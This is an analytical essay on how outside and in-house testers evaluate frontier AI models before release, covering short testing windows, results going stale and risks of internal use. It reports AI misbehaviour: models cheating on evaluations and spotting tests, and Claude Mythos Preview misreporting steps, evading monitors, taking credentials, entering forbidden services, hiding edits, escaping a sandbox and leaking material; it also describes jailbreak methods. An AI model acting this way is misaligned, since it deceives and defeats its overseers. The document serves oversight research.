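METR assessed whether GPT-5, or a somewhat better model built on it, could help cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research more than tenfold, by gaining and keeping the resources to run without human control, or by sabotaging work inside AI companies. It estimated GPT-5's time horizon on software tasks at 2 hours 17 minutes. A score that low is reassuring only if the model was not underperforming on purpose, so METR had another AI system read GPT-5's reasoning and sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model's training and abilities. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review of the reasoning helped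 it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also revealed many cases of cheating on the tests. METR concluded that, without a sharp break in the trend, GPT-5 and modest improvements on it were very unlikely to achieve the tenfold speed-up or to sustain themselves without human control.

Three weeks was enough to reach that conclusion, partly because GPT-5 was so far from the danger level that a rough measurement was sufficient. OpenAI had only three full working days between METR's preliminary results and the launch. If those results had been worrying, it would have had to postpone the launch to retrain the model and have METR test it again.

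METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows in more detail how testing time gets used up. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025. The next day it gained access to a version with visible reasoning and sent OpenAI its checklist. A newer checkpoint arrived on 7 November. OpenAI answered the most important questions on the 10th and confirmed on the 11th that the newer checkpoint was final. On the 12th it told METR that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on the 14th and published the final one on the 19th. Apart from passages about the early checkpoint, the final report contains only results obtained after the bug notice, so METR collected them in a week at most.

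An organisation with its tests ready can evidently work very fast, but the haste left gaps in METR's testing. METR had the final model attempt each of two long projects, which would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, only twice. It never completed a like-for-like comparison between its own agent software and OpenAI's. It also accepted OpenAI's answers to the checklist without verifying them. METR judged that none of these gaps threatened its conclusion, because the model was only a small step beyond GPT-5.

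### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, decided it could not reach a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February, twelve days after the first checkpoint. Apollo has indicated that it had less than twelve days for testing. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time" to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment.

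Apollo needed experiments that didn't yet exist, so a few more days with the same tests would not have been enough. It could have run its old tests and reported the scores, but readers would probably have taken good scores to mean the model was safe. Its refusal was therefore more informative than a weak assessment. The refusal also shows how little an outside tester can do to slow a release, since Anthropic disclosed Apollo's decision and launched the model without an assessment from Apollo.

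### The reports of shortened testing at OpenAI

TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its testing time. Eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested models for it said they had been given "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, and less than a week for o3. One person testing o3 called the shift "reckless". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

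The sources also said that testers had six months with GPT-4 and discovered some concerning capabilities only after two months. Windows Central repeats the claim and calls the capabilities dangerous. This is the most direct public evidence that testers can miss something important when they have little time, but it is weak. The accounts don't identify the capabilities or explain how they were found. OpenAI was giving its testers successive versions of GPT-4 during those months, so the later version may have had an ability that the first one lacked. Testers in 2022 also had few ready-made tests and little experience with models this strong, so a team today might find the same capabilities in a week.

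Testing time has shrunk to days for some testers but not for others. METR tested o3 for about three weeks. OpenAI had been giving it more time, from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, but gave it less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In July 2026, some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The drop from months for GPT-4 to weeks or days for later models is well documented, but it is much less clear whether testing periods have kept shrinking since 2024, because so few developers publish the dates.

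### Which tests extra staff and computers can speed up

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. They can use basic prompting, public benchmarks and standard attacks, but usually have no time to design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. The comparison with longer windows assumes the same number of staff, so more time also means more hours of expert work. A developer in a hurry might therefore hope to fit the same hours into less time by paying for more staff and computing power.

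That works for any test that splits into independent pieces. METR's suite for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 170 tasks, and a tester could run all of them at once. Automated red-teaming also splits up well. Before previewing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests without being redesigned for each. If the search divides evenly, it would take about a month on 1,000 A100s and less than three days on 10,000. Extra people can also attack a model in parallel, and Microsoft assigned more than 70 experts to GPT-5.

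Tests that involve long tasks are harder to shorten. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol spent several days at a time looking for flaws in browsers and other well-defended software. A tester with enough chips can run a hundred such searches at once, but each still takes several days, and some would not fit in a three-day testing window.

Building new tests takes even longer. METR measures a task's length mostly by how long human contractors take to complete it, so a 20-hour task requires at least 20 hours of human work before a model can be tested on it. In November 2025 METR had very few tasks that long. New tests can also be expensive. The testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and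 North Korean governments. Testers can do a lot of this work before a model arrives, but only for abilities and behaviour they already expect.

Trials with human participants are probably the slowest tests. To find out whether a model helps novices carry out dangerous laboratory work, researchers have to recruit people, give some of them the model, and wait while they do the experiments. OpenAI partly avoided the wait with GPT-5.6. The model exceeded the warning level on three of four biology tests, so OpenAI treated it as "High" risk as a precaution and added the safeguards for that level, while noting that laboratory studies might later change its view. If those safeguards were unnecessary, they cost money and inconvenienced some biologists. To assess the more serious "Critical" level, OpenAI relied on red-teaming, outside testing and three quick tests of biological design, and the model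 stayed below the warning level on all three. If those tests were misleading, OpenAI released the model with too little protection.

Interpreting results also takes time, which computers can't easily shorten. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard agent software. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. If METR excluded those attempts, the time horizon was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. More attempts would have filled some gaps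 in the data, but someone would still have had to decide what counted as a success.

Finally, the steps of a repair have to happen in order. Someone finds an attack, the developer reproduces it and changes the safeguards, and the tester attacks again. AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of red-teaming. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI could not verify the final configuration. OpenAI said its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that this configuration blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published figures for one full round. Its best automated attack solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks before the company strengthened the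 safeguards and none afterward. This is good evidence that the new safeguards stop that attack, but a new attack would need another round.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much a short window might miss. Suppose a model has one dangerous ability, and a team has the same small chance of discovering it on each day of testing, however long it has already looked. If discovery takes 60 days on average, the chance that the team has found it after t days is

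1 − e^(−t/60)

This gives about 5% after 3 days, 11% after 7, 37% after 28 and 95% after 180. The 60-day average is loosely based on a single case, the account of GPT-4. Under the same assumption, one discovery on day 60 is compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true average anywhere from 16 days to more than six years. The percentages are therefore only useful for comparing one plan with another.

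If N teams search in parallel, independently and at the same speed, the exponent becomes −Nt/60. Four teams would reach 37% in one week, where one team needs four weeks, and 26 teams would reach 95% in a week. On these assumptions, a rich developer could skip the wait by hiring more testers.

Preparation time weakens that conclusion. If every team needs five days to set up its software and learn how the model behaves, only the remaining t − 5 days count. Four teams then have a 12% chance after a week, hardly better than one team that needs no preparation. After three days, no number of teams would have any chance, because all of them would still be preparing.

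| Days | One team | Four teams | Four teams, 5 days of preparation | One team, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 18% | 0% | 14% |
| 7 | 11% | 37% | 12% | 28% |
| 28 | 37% | 85% | 78% | 58% |
| 180 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 90% |

The last column drops the assumption that all dangers are equally hard to find. Half of them take 10 days to find on average and half take 110, so the overall average is still 60. Testers with a short window now do much better, because they catch the easy ones, while testers with half a year do slightly worse. This is probably closer to reality, and it fits Charnock and colleagues' view that short windows reveal the obvious problems. Testers can infer little from a productive first week about what is left, because the remaining problems are mostly the hard ones.

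Teams aren't fully independent either. If they all use the same public benchmarks and attacks, the fourth team mostly rediscovers what the first three found. And if existing tests cannot reveal a third of the dangers, more teams or days cannot raise the chance of finding a danger above 67% until someone invents a better test. Apollo was in that position with Opus 4.6. The best plan is therefore probably to use several teams with different methods and give each enough time to build new tests, which would find much more than having twenty teams run the same tests over a weekend.

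### Twenty business days

The best-known standard for testing time is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025. It describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially novel systems. The code's wording leaves room for exceptions, though Charnock and colleagues read the 20-day minimum as a requirement for companies that sign.

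Almost none of the testing periods in the table meet it. AISI had six weekdays with Claude Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6, and SecureBio had six with GPT-5.5. METR came closest with GPT-5, with 17 working days between its first access and its preliminary results. It had exactly 20 if its access lasted until the day before release, but OpenAI and METR have not made clear whether it did.

Twenty business days is four weeks, so a single team in the worked example would find the dangerous ability 37% of the time, or 58% with mixed difficulty. The standard would give testers time to repeat doubtful results and adapt their methods, time that many of them now lack. If the account of the two months is right, four weeks would not have been enough for GPT-4.

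METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve published company policies address when or how often the developer will evaluate its models, but a developer can follow such a policy and still give an outside group only three days to test.

Better reporting would at least let readers see how long testers had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, developed with advice from 23 experts, for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. One criterion is whether the developer states how long people had to interpret the results before deployment. This is more useful to know than the length of access, because a tester may have a model for a week but only an afternoon to work out what the scores mean. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet this criterion by disclosing that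 it allowed just an afternoon. But developers might be embarrassed to publish such a short time, and outsiders could compare companies without relying on anonymous sources.

### The developers' case for short windows

Many new models are small improvements on models that testers have already studied. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Repeating every test would have made little sense. METR used similar reasoning with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where most of the argument had been ready since GPT-5. This is a good argument for short testing windows on minor updates, but it depends on the developer being right that the update is minor, which is one of the things outside testers are there to check.

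Developers can also point out that outside testing is only part of a model's testing. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5. It writes in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it spent "multiple weeks" finding weaknesses and strengthening its safeguards. In-house testers know the model better and can start earlier, but they work for a company that wants to launch, so their testing can't fully replace outside testing.

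Charnock and colleagues list the drawbacks of longer windows: the developer must assign staff to supervise the testers, the launch may slip, and the model may change so much during the 20 days that the results no longer apply to it. At the recent rate of progress, a further four-week delay is equivalent to about 1.2 points on Epoch's index. A developer can avoid much of this delay by letting testers in during post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, but they then test an earlier version. A sensible compromise would give testers several weeks with an early checkpoint to build and adapt their tests, then a shorter period to rerun them on the final one. Judging by METR's log, the rerun can take less than a week.

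### Problems that more days would not solve

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. METR thought that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily have identified its tasks as METR's. It found no evidence that the model was holding back, but wasn't sure that such evidence would be visible. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model may notice less often, or it may notice without mentioning it. In one of Apollo's tests, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples, which makes the results even harder to interpret.

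If a model recognises that it is being tested, an extra month of the same tests would mostly produce more doubtful data. More realistic tests help more. OpenAI replays past conversations with real users and lets the new model write the final reply. In these replays, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never reasoned about how it would be graded. Even so, six days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a caution to the model's system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

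Limits on access can reduce how much testing fits in a long window. Testers told Axios that they often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (word fragments) per task, so one attempt at each of its 170 tasks could use up to 5.4 billion tokens. If the cap were a million tokens a minute, an invented but plausible figure, that would take almost four days. Two groups sharing the connection would need about a week to make one attempt each. A developer could double the testing possible in the same window by raising the cap, without delaying the release.

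Outside testing also depends on the goodwill of the companies. A tester who asks for more time or publishes a harsh report has no guarantee of being invited to test the next model. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed the short testing windows and limited access to that dependence. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it uses access and tokens that the companies provide. Its agreement with OpenAI also gave the company the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR writes that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

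Testing a finished model may not be able to answer some questions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and OpenAI had told METR. If a later model behaves better, METR will want to know whether training removed the fault or taught the model to hide it. METR considers this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because the answer lies in the developer's internal systems. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that outside testing should move into the training period, since a misaligned model could do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. METR has already changed some of its work accordingly. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation of a new model between November 2025 and June 2026, but lists two broader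 risk assessment exercises in 2026, from February to March and from August to October.

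## When the model that was tested is not the model that is released

A developer that gives testers a model early in the release lag has weeks to fix what they find, but it will probably keep training the model in the meantime, so the results will describe a version that no customer will use. If it waits until the weights are final, the testers examine the model that will be released, but a serious problem then forces the developer to delay the launch or release the model without fixing it. In practice, developers often hand over a late but unfinished checkpoint. Whether the results still apply at launch depends on what changes in between: the weights, the safeguards and instructions around them, or the tools people use with the model.

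### Training that continues after the test

The mismatch probably did little harm with GPT-4.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), METR ran quick experiments on an earlier checkpoint, using agent software designed for o1, and estimated a time horizon of around 30 minutes. METR's results looked consistent with some that OpenAI shared from its own testing. OpenAI then ran a final round of automated tests on the version it launched, which would probably have revealed any large late gain in the abilities those tests covered. GPT-4.5 was also weaker than o1 on most of the dangerous-capability tests, so even a sizeable error was unlikely to matter.

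AISI called the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it received a week before release "an early snapshot", but Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes it as a late pre-deployment one. Anthropic compared the snapshot with the final model and found no significant differences on anything that it or the outside testers had studied. This is reassuring, but readers have to rely on Anthropic's own account of the comparison.

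Training can also change how informative a test result is. AISI found that its snapshot mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of scenarios, against 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic compared the final model with a snapshot from early in post-training and found that the final model was more likely to call a scenario a test and had stronger internal representations of fake and fictional content. When Anthropic suppressed such representations, the model sometimes behaved worse, though never worse than the company's two previous models. A low rate of bad behaviour is therefore weaker evidence late in training than early on, since the model may be behaving well partly because it recognises the test.

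The best-documented mismatch of 2026 involves Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps, that would take a person about 20 hours. The checkpoint that AISI tested before deployment completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which completed the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

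Ten attempts are too few to prove much, since a gap that wide would appear by luck about a quarter of the time even if both checkpoints were equally good at the first attack. But other tests point the same way. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that an early internal checkpoint was about as strong as GPT-5.5, while the April version, which Anthropic gave to its partners, was much stronger. By Epoch's trend line, the difference amounts to three or four months of normal progress, with wide margins of error. Some sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating because Mythos Preview seemed no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch thinks they may have been right about the early version, which produced some of the benchmark results.

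AISI's first results therefore understated the capabilities of the model the partners received. This probably didn't affect who got access, since Anthropic was already withholding the model from the public. The same error could have mattered a great deal for a model headed for general release.

Early results can also overstate how well the released model performs. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of abstract puzzles, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained that version on some of the benchmark's public puzzles. When o3 came out almost four months later, OpenAI confirmed that it was a different version, according to an update to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The December scores were accurate, but customers could not assume they applied to the released model.

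### Changed safeguards and instructions

A model with the same weights can behave differently at launch if the developer has changed its filters or its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation. OpenAI warned that GPT-4.5's scores might "vary slightly" in production for such reasons. That is a fair description for knowledge tests, but a new filter can reverse the result of a safeguard test by blocking an attack that worked in week 1 or letting through one that failed. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 prompted OpenAI to change the model's safeguards, and AISI could not verify the final version.

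Developers can reduce this problem by testing abilities and safeguards separately. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards can hide what a model can do, and that testers get a better estimate from a version that doesn't refuse. Results from that version stay valid even if the developer changes its filters. Safeguard tests have to come late and should continue after launch, as OpenAI said its automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6 would.

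No single test covers every configuration, because business customers write their own system prompts. Anthropic reports that some users got around the refusals of earlier Claude models just by assigning the model a role, such as chemical weapons consultant. Testers therefore have to test the developer's default prompt and also look for the worst prompt a customer could write.

### How an unchanged model becomes more capable

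A long lag creates a problem even if the developer does not change the model. People keep getting better at elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. They find clearer prompts, extra tools, and better scaffolds (software that breaks a task into steps, runs the model on each and stores its notes). If a company tests a model in January and releases it unchanged in July, users will have methods that the testers did not.

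The standard reference on these gains is *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining*, a 2023 review of 16 methods by Davidson and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarises the review as finding that the methods generally took less than 1% of the computing power used in pre-training and improved models about as much as five times more pre-training would have. But the evidence covers a short period, since nearly all the methods date from 2022 and 2023, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes. Developers have since built many of them into their models, so another fivefold gain is not assured.

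Testing one unchanged model at launch and again six months later, using the best methods available each time, would directly measure how test results age. The 2025 and 2026 measurements are less direct, and *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) comes closest. In its experiments, AI models wrote scaffolds for a fixed model, GPT-5.4-mini. On one platform, scaffolds written by stronger models raised accuracy by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for scaffolds GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself. Stronger models usually arrive later, so an old model can improve when a new one writes its scaffold. But the experiments didn't compare scaffolds from different dates, so they don't show how fast this happens.

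Another 2026 comparison shows how much a scaffold can change a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the benchmark's official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with a version that used similar settings.

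These gaps show that a test can understate what customers have from the first day. They don't show ageing, because OpenAI already used both settings in its products when it ran the comparison. ARC Prize's François Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepted such settings as fair if all users can have them, but noted that scores are harder to compare when different companies' models are tested with different settings. For safety testing, comparability matters less than finding the most a user could achieve. A developer can help with very little effort by telling testers which settings its product will use.

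Spending more on each task has a similar effect. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt at its network attack test, and performance was still rising at that limit. If running a model becomes cheaper, users can afford longer attempts than the testers made. Because of the lag, the test results are already out of date at launch. All these gains continue after launch, and a model will probably improve more during a year on sale than during a ten-week wait before release.

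### A ten-week example

In this invented example, outside testers examine a checkpoint in the week of 4 January. In the week of 25 January, the developer retrains it to reduce deception and improve its coding. The developer replaces the filters in the week of 22 February and launches the model with a new coding tool in the week of 8 March.

| Result from week 1 | Does it hold at launch? | What to check again |
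|---|---|---|
| The model completes a network attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Probably, as a minimum | Whether the rate has risen |
| The model never completes a harder attack | Unknown | Everything, with the new coding tool |
| The model deceives users in 2% of scenarios | No | Behaviour in new scenarios |
| A jailbreak gets past the filters | Unknown | The old attack first, then new ones |
| The network attack takes human experts 20 hours | Yes | Nothing |

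Evidence that a model can do something dangerous stays valid much longer than evidence that it can't. Retraining may teach the model to refuse, but anyone who gets past the refusal can often still use the ability. The model's failure on the harder attack is weak evidence after week 4, because either the retraining or the new tool could have enabled it to succeed. The deception test needs new scenarios because the retraining may have fixed the model's behavior only in the old ones.

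If the testers rerun the ability and behaviour tests in week 5, the developer has four weeks left for repairs. The testers can't test the final filters until week 8. If they then find a fault that needs retraining, they'll have to check the model's abilities and behaviour again. The early test was still useful, because it prompted the earlier retraining and gave the testers a baseline for comparison.

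### Freezing the model, or testing only what changed

The simplest remedy is to freeze the candidate, so that the developer releases exactly the weights that the testers had. The developer then cannot use the testing time to improve the model. A freeze of 20 business days, the testing time in the EU's code of practice, means giving up four weeks of possible gains, and the developer must break the freeze if testers find a fault in the weights. Freezing the weights also doesn't address new tools given to the model after testing. A freeze is most useful in the last week or two before release, when the developer has little left to add.

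A remedy that takes less work is to test only what has changed. *Scope of testing*, a copy of part of OpenAI's o1 system card, lists a near-final checkpoint and the version released on 5 December 2024. Between the two, OpenAI improved how well the model followed instructions and formats, and it judged that its earlier frontier tests still applied. That judgement was reasonable for such a small change, but a later version of the same model can be much stronger, as happened with Mythos Preview.

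A quick comparison of the two versions can check that judgement, but it may take more computation than expected. Testers would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 30% to 60% on AISI's network attack, at the usual 5% significance level. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that one test could use as many as 8.4 billion tokens. Comparing the versions on many short tasks takes far fewer tokens, but it can miss gains that appear only in long tasks.

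Anthropic has also used a method that exaggerates the change so that it shows up in fewer samples. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Anthropic combined the scores of two versions:

amplified = new + α × (new − old)

The formula gives the new model when α is 0 and adds the difference between the versions a second time when α is 1. Anthropic used this method to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4, and the amplified model recognised tests more often and sometimes earlier. The method can suggest where to look, but it doesn't measure how the released model will behave. It also requires scores from both versions, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers often see only a model's outputs.

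### Expiry dates and retesting rules

A developer can also set an expiry date for its test results and retest the model when they expire. Only this remedy is aimed directly at new tools and methods. The work grows with the number of models. A company that launches one every six or seven weeks and keeps each on sale for a year would run about eight retests a year on top of eight launch tests. The developer also has to decide in advance what to do if a model already on sale fails a retest.

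A fixed retest interval is easy to check, but it doesn't adjust to how fast models improve. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, so it would grow about 2.4-fold between tests six months apart. A rule that requires a retest after a set gain in capability would respond faster, but the company would need to do some testing to notice the gain. Retesting at whichever limit comes first avoids the worst failures of each rule.

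By December 2025, few companies had made specific promises about how often they would test their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies. On evaluation frequency, Anthropic received 100% because its policy set both a time interval and a limit based on computing power. The South Korean company Naver received 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less. At least four of the nine policies that METR counted as covering evaluation frequency must therefore be too vague about it to score more than 10%.

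The policies were weaker still at accounting for better tools and methods. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and Microsoft the top score, 50%, for considering how such improvements affect test results, and again seven companies scored 10% or less. Microsoft came closest to setting an expiry date for test results, promising to re-evaluate models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Ten companies scored 10% or less on tracking risks outside the model, such as the falling cost of elicitation. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may retest more or less often than its policy requires. But without a written rule, outsiders can't tell when a retest is overdue.

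### Evaluators inside the company

Developers already run some tests throughout training. Outsiders could do the same if they worked inside the company and saw each version as it appeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

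Embedded evaluators could see what the developer changed after a test and decide whether to repeat the test, instead of relying on the developer's judgement that the change was small. They could also ask for problems to be fixed during training, when a fix is less likely to delay the launch. They wouldn't have time to test every checkpoint fully, so someone would still have to choose which ones to test fully.

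The arrangement has drawbacks for both sides. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders with deeper access could leak secrets, or carry know-how to rivals if they work for several companies. They think confidentiality agreements and access controls can address most of these risks. Evaluators may also lose some independence if they spend every day with the people they assess. A permanent team at each company would also occupy many of the few people who can do this work.

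Such access would still be voluntary unless the law required it. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development. But AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Neither Anthropic nor AISI has disclosed whether AISI will receive the model later.

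## Use inside the company before the public gets the model

Developers usually start using a model internally before they release it. Once a checkpoint is good enough, staff can use it to write code, run experiments, produce training data and help build its successor. Delaying only the public release therefore does not reduce the risks of internal use, and during the delay few people outside the company know what the model can do.

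*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) predicted that companies would use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else had access. The main attraction is speed, because a model that can do part of a researcher's job lets the company develop its next model sooner. By September 2026, Claude models led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to figures cited in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026). Some of that work may use models that customers already have, but the newest model is normally the most useful for research, so staff have good reason to switch to it early.

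Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes six ways internal use could go badly wrong. The model could deliberately do poor safety research in general, or undermine particular projects. It could hide backdoors in code, or corrupt the data that the company will use to train later models. It could copy its own weights to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without anyone's permission. All of this could happen before the model had any customers. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to do most of these things. The company judged the overall risk to be higher than for earlier models but still very low, partly because it did not believe the model had dangerous goals of its own.

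### Claude Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff used to get a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. With Mythos Preview, those tests showed such a large gain in ability that Anthropic kept the model out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours and let only a small group use it. During that time, specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security looked for signs that the model might act against the company.

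Anthropic ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. It lists an automated audit of the model's behaviour, tests of a version altered to be less likely to notice it was being tested, and checks on whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities or could get past monitoring. Anthropic also gave the model a week of real prompts from its coding agents, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important encryption keys.

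The model refused to steal, even under pressure, and the reviewers found no sign of consistent harmful goals. But they found that it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. They recommended going ahead, research leaders agreed, and staff began using the model widely on 24 February 2026.

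The worst behaviour appeared only afterwards, mostly in monitored internal use. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped every similar evaluation anyone was running, despite warnings to be careful. The model also published internal technical material on a public web page against a user's wishes. It searched computer memory for login credentials and got into services that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it. In one case it edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the project's history. In a test, it was asked to escape from a secured computer and message a researcher. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

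Anthropic is fairly confident that the model had no hidden aim and was recklessly trying to finish its assigned tasks. That is plausible, since the incidents usually began when something blocked the task. But the distinction may matter little to a company that has just lost its experiments.

The public learned of this when Anthropic published the system card and the risk update on 7 April, six weeks after wide internal use began. Anthropic still gave the model only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

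### Why the review missed the worst behaviour

Anthropic later reviewed the exercise and found that it had not tested the model enough on long tasks, where it most feared problems. Its automated auditor had trouble simulating long working sessions convincingly. Restricting access to a small group made the test safer, but the model was used for fewer kinds of work than it soon would be. The team had only 24 hours, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures.

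The worst behaviour was also too rare for a one-day review to find reliably. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. If something happens once in n trials on average, testers need about 3n trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That means at least 30,000 responses for the attempts to get around restrictions and 3 million transcripts for the cover-ups. Targeted tests can provoke a rare behaviour more often than ordinary work does, but testers have to know roughly what to look for.

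Internal use was therefore a valuable test, because it gave Anthropic a far larger and more varied sample of the model's behaviour than the review had. If Anthropic had launched the model the day after the review, customers would have discovered the faults that internal use exposed. Anthropic instead had time to add training exercises that tempted the model to exceed its permissions or destroy things, and penalised it when it did. The company also added filters against leaks of confidential data. In the final version, Anthropic found no clear cover-ups, though the model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

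But the test took place on real systems. Staff lost experiments, and internal material reached the public internet. These harms were tolerable, so testing Mythos Preview internally was probably worth it. Doing so would be much harder to justify with a model whose first serious failure could not be undone, or one that hid its actions well enough that monitoring found nothing. Anthropic wrote that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them internally, and that the surprise "sets a concerning precedent".

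In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) conclude that tests before deployment are necessary but can't be the main means of control. They want more emphasis on gradual rollout, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated decisions about whether a model may stay in use. Inside a company, this would mean giving a new model low-stakes work first and adding access to important systems only as the monitoring results come in. OpenAI moved toward this when it restricted internal use of GPT-6 Astra for a period. Such restrictions slow the company's own research, which is probably why developers have been reluctant to keep them in place for long.

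### Is public release still the important barrier?

Hobbhahn thinks much of the debate about release dates focuses on the wrong moment. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios, arguing that a capable, misaligned model will already do harm during training or internal tests. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

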